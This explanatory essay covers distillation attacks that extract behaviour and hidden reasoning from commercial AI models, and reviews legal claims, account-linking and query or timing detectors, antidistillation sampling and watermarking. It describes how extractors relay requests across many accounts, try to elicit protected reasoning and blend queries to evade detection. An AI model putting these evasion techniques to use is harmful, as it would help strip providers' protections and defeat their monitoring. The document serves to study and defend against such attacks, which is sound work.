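Google called the Gemini campaign intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. That description is hard to apply to ordinary answers, because the provider sells them to anyone who opens an account.

In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) reviews the possible claims against distillation under US law. He rules out copyright because distillation doesn't copy the model's software, and because AI-generated text has no human author unless a person contributed enough to it. Patent law is also a poor fit, since training on a model's replies doesn't by itself copy a patented method.

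Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Sokhansanj argues that ordinary outputs can hardly qualify as trade secrets when every customer can get them.

The best counterargument is that a batch of replies may reveal something no single reply does. An operator with thousands of coordinated accounts might learn more about a model than any ordinary customer could. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a US appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over collecting life insurance quotes in bulk from a website. The defendant had allegedly gathered enough of the database behind the quotes to become a competitive threat.

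Sokhansanj thinks the case doesn't apply to distillation, because it concerned a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. Another difference in his favour is that someone who collects enough quotes has part of the database itself, while someone who collects Claude's replies has no part of Claude, only examples from which another model may learn similar behaviour.

Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes a theory that the trade secret is everything a model learned through expensive training, which its owner has released only through controlled access. The theory explains why a provider might believe its secret was stolen even though it sold every reply. But a student model that gives similar answers may have learned to produce them in its own way, so a court would still have to decide whether the student had acquired the secret.

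The provider would also have to deal with reverse engineering, or studying a product to find out how it works. US law treats this as a legitimate way to learn a trade secret. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) adds that courts have held that breaking a service's terms doesn't make reverse engineering improper. The firm was discussing a dispute over the hidden instructions in OpenEvidence's product, so the question already arises with language models.

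Providers have a stronger claim over protected reasoning than over ordinary answers, because they deliberately hide the reasoning. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full private reasoning, but he saw no evidence that they could. Two months later, Anthropic reported that some attempts to obtain it had worked. The Tribune reports that OpenAI has also confirmed weaknesses found by outside researchers. Sokhansanj's exception may therefore apply to some of these campaigns, although nobody has tested the argument in court. He mentions one lawsuit that included a trade-secret claim over jailbreaking, but the parties settled before a ruling on the merits.

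European law raises similar doubts about whether ordinary answers can be trade secrets. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, questions how outputs can be secret when thousands of users can see them. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive also allows some reverse engineering of lawfully acquired products, unless a contract restricts it. A provider's terms could therefore matter more in Europe than under the American decisions.

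Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* calls contract law "the real battleground" because most leading developers' terms prohibit using outputs for distillation. OpenAI's revised rules apply to people who commission extraction or carry it out for someone else, even if they never train the resulting model. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid customers from sharing their API keys.

Contract claims also have limits. A company that buys transcripts from a reseller may never have agreed to the provider's terms, and a provider must identify the person behind a false account before it can sue them.

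The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, may also apply to false accounts. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the act as covering people who enter parts of a computer system that are closed to them, but not people who use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. According to Sokhansanj, a customer who merely breaks the terms by training on Claude's replies is therefore unlikely to be liable, but someone who regains access under a false identity after a ban might be.

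He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to reach protected records. Using stolen API keys, as Anthropic describes, resembles that case more closely than opening an account under an invented name does. Either way, a prosecutor would need evidence of how the operator got access, and the wording of the prompts would matter much less.

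## Judging whether a batch of traffic is extraction

A provider often has to decide within hours, from its own logs, whether to interrupt a customer who may be doing ordinary work, whereas a prosecutor can take months to find out who was behind an account. The provider can err by letting an extractor continue or by interrupting an honest customer, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

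### What each level of traffic can show

A provider can judge a single prompt, everything one account sends, or a group of accounts that seem to belong together. It can also compare its findings with those of other providers.

| Level | What it can show | What it usually can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An attempt to get something the provider doesn't sell, such as hidden reasoning | What the customer will do with an ordinary answer |
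| Account | High volume, repeated templates, a narrow range of subjects | Whether the account is one of many |
| Linked accounts | The size of the whole batch, and signs of a single operator | Whether the operator is an extractor or an ordinary company |
| Several providers | A batch that someone has split between services | Whether the replies went into training |

Prompt-level checks work best against attempts to extract hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced new safeguards in October, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that they include two classifiers that look for direct or indirect attempts to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI also added checks that can hold back a reply that might expose protected reasoning while the model is still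 writing it. Neither check would catch the data-analyst prompt from Anthropic's February post, because the reply contains only the ordinary output that Anthropic sells and no hidden reasoning.

Anthropic has what it calls behavioural fingerprinting systems for accounts, and separate tools for finding coordinated activity across many accounts. It hasn't explained how either works. KultureGeek lists repetition, similar wording, payment methods and the rhythm of requests as the signals that connect accounts.

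Linking accounts matters because banning them one at a time achieves little. Anthropic calls the resellers' networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one it bans.

Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week for unauthorised distillation, and that this activity increased significantly over the summer of 2026. OKdiario adds that OpenAI attributes some of the attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot. These figures measure how much OpenAI enforces its rules, not how often its judgments are correct or how many operators are involved. One operator who runs 1,000 accounts and has to replace them all every week would account for 52,000 bans in a year.

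Providers can see more by pooling what they know. OpenAI shares indicators of compromise (technical traces of a campaign, such as internet addresses) with other model providers. After the July campaign, it also passed its findings to the Frontier Model Forum and government channels, according to Tom's Hardware.

Sharing can also spread a mistake. If one provider wrongly flags a translation agency and circulates its internet address, a second provider may flag the agency because of that warning. The agency then has two flags against it, but only one provider has judged its traffic.

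### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to an extraction campaign. The provider uses a test that flags 90% of the campaign's accounts and 1% of honest ones.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 1,000 | 900 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags (8.3%) are correct, even though the test gives the right result for about 99% of all accounts. Most flags fall on honest customers because there are 999 honest accounts for each one in the campaign.

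Catching every campaign account would raise the share of correct flags only to 9.1%. Reducing false positives helps much more. If the test wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest accounts instead of 1%, it would produce 999 wrong flags, and 47% of all flags would be correct.

Anthropic claims a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The figure seems to apply to the classifiers that protect Claude's reasoning, not to every judgement that an account is distilling Claude. It is also unclear whether the rate is per request or per account. If one request in a thousand were wrongly flagged at random, an honest customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once.

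The errors would probably fall mainly on certain customers. Someone who uses Claude to write recipes might never trigger the classifier, while a company that builds tools for checking how models reason might trigger it every day. That company's error rate could be much higher than the 0.1% average. KultureGeek notes that the figures are Anthropic's own measurements and that nobody has independently audited them.

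Providers can reduce false positives by testing traffic in two stages. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes the extraction classifier as a two-stage system, and Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the benefit of this design for stopping jailbreaks. A first classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic, and a more accurate one that uses more compute checks only what the first has flagged. Providers can tolerate more false alarms from the first classifier because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

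For example, a first stage that flagged 5% of the 999,000 honest accounts would pass 49,950 to the second stage. If the second stage cleared 98% of those, 999 would still be wrongly flagged. The second stage can remove wrong flags only if it can detect the first stage's errors. If both stages classify a request for worked solutions as an attempt to get hidden reasoning, the wrong flag remains.

### Adding up several signals

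Several weak signals can be convincing together. To combine them, a provider can give each signal a likelihood ratio, which is the share of campaign accounts that show it divided by the share of honest accounts that do.

| Signal | Campaign accounts | Honest accounts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same template as other accounts | 60% | 3% | 20 |
| Same payment method | 30% | 1% | 30 |
| Coordinated timing | 50% | 5% | 10 |

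These percentages are invented for illustration. The provider starts with the odds for an account it knows nothing about, which are 1 to 999, and multiplies them by each ratio:

Odds = 1/999 × 20 × 30 × 10 = 6,000/999, or about 6 to 1

Odds of 6 to 1 mean a probability of about 86%. Each signal alone would leave the probability at 3% or less.

Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the signals are independent within each group. Among honest accounts, for instance, sharing a payment method would have to be unrelated to sharing a template. But a company that pays for 50 analysts with one card may well give them all the same template, and they probably start work at about the same time. The three signals then have one innocent cause, but multiplying their ratios treats them as three separate pieces of evidence.

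Suppose instead that half of the honest accounts with a shared payment method also share a template, and 60% of those have coordinated timing. For campaign accounts, suppose the figures are 75% and 90%. The next table shows how many accounts remain as the provider adds each signal.

| Signals present | Campaign, if independent | Honest, if independent | Campaign, if related | Honest, if related |
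|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 300 | 9,990 | 300 | 9,990 |
| Payment and template | 180 | 300 | 225 | 4,995 |
| All three | 90 | 15 | 203 | 2,997 |
| Share that belongs to the campaign | 86% | | 6% | |

If the signals are related, the provider would be right about only 6% of the accounts that show all three, even though each signal alone is as common as before. That is slightly worse than with the single test in the earlier example.

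A provider can avoid this error by taking a sample of customers it knows to be honest and counting how many show all three signals, instead of multiplying three separate ratios. The sample would have to include plenty of companies with many staff, since they cause the problem.

A provider could also look for contradictions between what customers claim and what they do. Fifty accounts that openly belong to one company and share its card are unremarkable. If the same accounts claim to belong to unrelated students in a dozen countries, the shared card is much stronger evidence, because the innocent explanation no longer fits. However, the card could just as easily belong to a reseller as to a company building a training set.

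### Detectors that compare queries

Researchers have tried to detect extraction from the queries alone. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues introduced in 2018, was designed mainly for image classifiers. It measures how far each new query is from the most similar earlier query by the same customer. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Some early extraction methods made new images by slightly altering old ones, which made the distances depart from that curve.

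PRADA may miss an attacker who sends natural queries, because the distances between those queries may look natural too. This is a serious problem for language models, because extraction prompts are usually ordinary questions or tasks. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied PRADA's original procedure to text. It raised alarms for 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so the alarms didn't help distinguish the two groups.

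Their own detector compares a whole window of traffic with past traffic that the provider believes to be honest. A small model first turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar queries get similar lists. The detector then calculates a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In its squared form, it is:

MMD² = average similarity within past traffic + average similarity within the new window − 2 × average similarity between the two

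Suppose the average similarity within past traffic is 0.40. If the new window contains the same mixture of queries, its internal similarity and its similarity to past traffic will also be about 0.40, giving 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.80 = 0. If the window is full of similar medical questions, its internal similarity might be 0.50 and its similarity to past traffic 0.35, giving 0.40 + 0.50 − 0.70 = 0.20.

The researchers compared many pairs of honest samples and set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the results, so they needed no examples of extraction. The table shows results on windows of 1,500 queries for the detector and for a version of PRADA that they adapted to the same task.

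| Share of the window from an extractor | Alarms from MMD | Alarms from adapted PRADA |
|---|---|---|
| None (false positives) | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 58.2% |
| All | 100% | 77.8% |

The detector works much better on large windows. In a smaller set of tests, when the extractor sent 10% of the queries, it flagged 93.6% of windows with 1,500 queries but only 4.8% of windows with 100. Moonshot's relay accounts averaged 56 requests in ten days, so a provider would have to combine many accounts to fill a window. If the provider can already tell which accounts belong together, it has solved much of the problem by other means. If it combines accounts at random, the extractor's share may be well below 5%.

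Liu and colleagues also tried choosing queries that looked more like normal traffic. In a test on film reviews, this reduced detection of a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but also reduced the student model's accuracy from 76% to 67%. An operator who blends in may therefore get worse training data, although the researchers acknowledge that stronger attempts might do better.

The detector also depends on past traffic being free of extraction queries. When Liu and colleagues replaced 5% of it with such queries, the false-positive rate on clean traffic rose to 62.7%. A provider's old logs may contain extraction it never noticed.

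A detector with a low false-positive rate in these tests could still flag honest businesses. MMD measures whether traffic is unusual, not whether someone is using it for training. The honest windows in each test came from the same source as the past traffic, so they included no new customers with unusual but legitimate work. If a hospital started sending discharge letters to a service that mostly handled film reviews, the detector would probably raise an alarm.

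The extraction queries were also simpler than those in the 2026 campaigns. They were medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text based on Wikipedia. None of the tests involved agents' coding sessions or attempts to collect hidden reasoning.

### Detectors that compare timing

Relayed customer requests may look normal even to a detector that compares queries. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) ignores the text and uses only the times when each request arrives and its answer finishes.

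Suppose eight programs share 40 accounts. Each program sends a request, waits for the full answer, then sends another from an account chosen at random. No more than eight requests are ever in progress at once, whichever accounts they come from. If each program has a request in progress 80% of the time, the total stays close to 6.4. With 40 unrelated customers, the total would vary much more.

Khilar measures this with a ratio:

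R = variance of the total number of requests in progress / sum of the variances for each account

Variance measures how much a number moves around its average. The ratio is about 1 for unrelated accounts. In the example, it is (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8/40), or about 0.2, because one account tends to become busy as another becomes free.

The method works best when the provider has already identified a few of the accounts by other means. In one set of tests, Khilar started with 20% of a group's accounts and ranked all the others by how well their timing fitted. The score was the chance that an account from the group would rank above an unrelated one, so guessing would score 0.5. After 20 minutes, several kinds of group scored between 0.92 and 1.00, while others scored as low as 0.64.

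Even with a high score, many honest accounts can rank near the top. For one group that scored above 0.9 in an earlier run, Khilar took as many top-ranked accounts as the group contained. Of these, 28% were unrelated to the group, so a provider that banned every account on such a list would ban many honest users.

The tests also included an honest company that spread its work over ten accounts. The company scored 1.00 after 20 minutes, so the method linked its accounts just as well as it linked those of any campaign. Khilar accepts this limit and concludes that timing shows whether accounts share machinery, but not why they share it.

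A provider can test a suspected link between two accounts by delaying some answers. For each request, it randomly chooses whether to delay the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds. If the second account's requests tend to arrive later after a delayed answer on the first, one program is probably running both accounts. Because the provider made the random choices, it can redraw them thousands of times and calculate how often chance alone would produce an equally strong pattern.

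In Khilar's tests, this added 76 milliseconds to the average answer. A person reading on a screen would hardly notice, because the text has already appeared by then. Khilar recommends it only for accounts already under suspicion. It is stronger evidence than coordinated timing alone, since two customers who both start work at nine o'clock wouldn't respond to each other's delays. However, accounts belonging to the same honest company would also respond this way.

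Khilar also used three hours of real traffic from Chutes, a service that runs AI models. The detectors flagged at most 4% of randomly chosen groups of accounts and correctly classified 10 of 11 groups that Khilar had inserted. They also found two apparent relays in the real data, one with 46 accounts and one with 56. But a search for inserted groups failed when it had no known accounts to start from. At a false-alarm rate of up to 4%, a search of 10,000 groups would also produce up to 400 wrong flags.

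This traffic is real, but it doesn't include a confirmed extraction campaign. Khilar inserted the groups, and nobody established what the two relays were for. Liu and colleagues tested their detector only on existing collections of queries. Anthropic and OpenAI have logs from real campaigns but haven't released them for outside tests of these methods. So outsiders don't know how often the providers' account-linking tools wrongly flag honest companies with many staff or miss campaigns made up of relayed requests.

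### How much proof each response needs

A provider doesn't need the same confidence for every response. Let p be the probability that an account belongs to an extractor, B the harm that acting would prevent if it does, and C the harm that acting would cause if the customer is honest. Acting is worthwhile when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C)

The table applies this to some invented costs. Only their relative size matters.

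| Response | Harm prevented (B) | Harm to an honest customer (C) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Temporary usage limit | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| Ban | 100 | 900 | 90% |

Given these harms, the first test in this section would justify an identity check, since 8.3% of its flags are correct, but not a limit or a ban. Even the 86% from multiplying three signals would fall just short of the threshold for a ban. A provider that considered extraction ten times as harmful would accept much weaker evidence, so two companies could reasonably act differently on the same logs.

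Identity checks are the mildest of these responses, though they can burden people who have trouble proving who they are or need privacy for their work. Anthropic says it has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people setting up false accounts most often exploited those routes. A reseller might still pass the checks by paying a real person to register.

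Usage limits mainly affect heavy users. They would slow down a law firm with thousands of contracts more than an extraction campaign spread thinly over many accounts.

Bans do the most harm to wrongly accused customers. A company whose product runs on Claude could lose its whole service, while an operator with a network of false accounts loses much less from each ban.

Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks. KultureGeek reports that this began on 24 September and applies where Anthropic says its filter's error rate is below 0.1%. The charge makes repeated attempts more expensive for anyone paying with their own money, but does little to deter someone with a stolen card. At an error rate of 0.1%, an honest customer who sends 100,000 requests a month would have 100 blocked by mistake and would pay for them. Those failures might matter to the customer even if the charge is trivial.

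Some restrictions don't require judging anyone. According to KultureGeek, only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning trace that Claude Sonnet 5.5 produces for it, and older Claude models can no longer read traces from newer ones. The Tribune reports that OpenAI similarly blocked a method that let someone with another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents. These rules can't produce a false accusation because they apply to everyone, but Anthropic's changes forced some customers to adapt their software.

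According to The Tribune, Anthropic acknowledged in its October post that it had turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue. That suggests the company takes the problem seriously, although some of the lost payments might have come from stolen cards. The amount turned away doesn't show that all the traffic came from extractors, because Anthropic used its own detection tools to decide what to turn away.

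### Answers that are hard to learn from

A provider can send a suspected extractor answers that are less useful for training, instead of blocking it. Google says it has real-time defences with this effect, and Anthropic said in February that it was developing such safeguards that wouldn't make Claude worse for legitimate customers.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes one method. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for its next token, and the method favours those that would do the most damage to a student model. The provider can't see the operator's student, so it uses a stand-in model of its own. For each possible token, it estimates how much the stand-in's penalty on a set of test problems would rise if it trained on that token. It then adjusts the teacher's probabilities:

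new weight of a token = p × exp(λ × d)

Here p is the teacher's original probability for the token, d is the estimated rise in the stand-in's penalty, and λ controls the strength of the effect. If λ is zero, the teacher writes normally.

Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.5 and "thus" 0.4, and λ × d is 0 for "so" and 0.5 for "thus". The new weights are 0.50 and about 0.66, so "thus" becomes the more likely choice. A reader would hardly notice one such change, but a long trace contains thousands of choices.

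In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a student that gets better at reproducing the teacher's text usually gets better at new problems too. This method is meant to prevent that. The student's loss on the collected traces can still fall during training while its loss on new problems rises, so the operator may not discover the damage until testing the student.

In a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling* published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker describes a test in which the teacher model solved 80% of the problems. A student model trained on the teacher's ordinary traces solved 62%, and one trained on the altered traces solved about 45%. Most of the altered text looked reasonable, but computer codes appeared in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expected that filtering could get around this defence.

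The researchers compared the two students at the same level of teacher accuracy. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how much accuracy honest customers would lose, since the teacher may be able to solve more than 80% of the problems when it writes normally. Those customers would also have to read explanations with strange fragments in them, which might be a minor annoyance in a chatbot but could make an answer unusable in a document for a court or a hospital.

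An operator can also change the training method in response. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a game between a teacher that must remain useful and a student that adapts. The goal is to find teacher outputs that limit what even the best-adapted student can learn. Testing a defence against one student with a fixed training method is easier and may make the defence look stronger than it is.

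The method also works better for some kinds of material than others. A long trace can be worded in many ways, but a grade may be a single number, and changing it gives the customer the wrong grade. In coding, a collector can run tests and discard broken programs, though a working program with a misleading explanation would still pass.

### Secretly giving a customer worse answers

A provider that applies an alteration to everyone doesn't have to accuse anyone of extraction, but all its customers get a worse service. Applying the alteration only to suspects spares most customers, but the whole burden then falls on those the provider has wrongly flagged.

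In the earlier example, the provider wrongly flagged 9,990 accounts. If each received 100 altered answers, and the alteration made an extra 5% of answers wrong, honest customers would receive about 50,000 additional errors. Some would do little harm, such as a mistake in a recipe. But an engineer might use a faulty calculation, or a small business might decide the model was unreliable and cancel its subscription.

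A banned customer can appeal, but one who secretly gets degraded answers doesn't know to, and will probably blame the model or their own prompt. The provider then misses the successful appeals that would show where its detector goes wrong, and might record very few mistakes only because it hid them from the customers affected.

Secrecy keeps an operator from switching accounts, which may justify hiding which signals triggered the alteration and exactly what the provider changed. It is a weaker reason for making an answer wrong. A provider could instead shorten the explanation or withhold the reasoning summary, which would make the answer less useful for training without misleading the customer.

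If a provider uses stronger measures, it could have people review a random sample of the affected accounts and publish how many were honest. It could also say in its terms that it may alter answers when it suspects extraction. That would give customers with important work a reason to ask about their status, without revealing to anyone running an extraction when the measure was in use.

### Evidence in a released model

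To show that a company trained on the replies, a provider could look for traces of its own text in the company's released model.

One possible trace is a statistical watermark. At each step, the provider uses a secret key to split the possible next tokens into two halves and makes its model slightly favour one half. Someone with the key can detect the pattern by counting the favoured tokens, though a reader can't see it. A student model trained on enough of this text may pick up the preference, much as the student models of Gudibande and colleagues picked up ChatGPT's style.

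Suppose the provider collects 10,000 tokens from a suspected student. Without the watermark, about 5,000 should fall in the favoured halves, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,200 would be four standard deviations too high, and chance alone would produce a result that extreme about once in 30,000 tests. The calculation treats each token as independent evidence, so the provider should leave out repeated phrases. It should also run the test on models that couldn't have trained on its text, to check that they give normal results.

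The watermark's trace in the student could easily be too faint to find. The student may have trained on a small amount of watermarked text mixed with much more text from elsewhere, and later reinforcement learning can change how it writes. Code is harder to watermark than an essay because the next token often has fewer acceptable choices. A student that learned only from grades would have no watermarked text to imitate.

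A positive result would support the claim that the company trained on the teacher's text, but it wouldn't show how the company got the text. Other people may have posted it online. The provider could narrow down the source by using a different key for each group of suspected accounts. If a released model showed the pattern for one group's key and no other, its training data probably included text sent to those accounts.

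Testing many keys makes a chance match more likely. With 1,000 keys, there would be about a 3% chance of at least one result as extreme as the one above, so the provider would need more text or a stronger pattern. The provider would also have to apply the watermark before the operator collected the replies, which means suspecting the accounts while they were still active. A company could still say it had bought the data from an intermediary without knowing where it came from, and the watermark couldn't disprove that.
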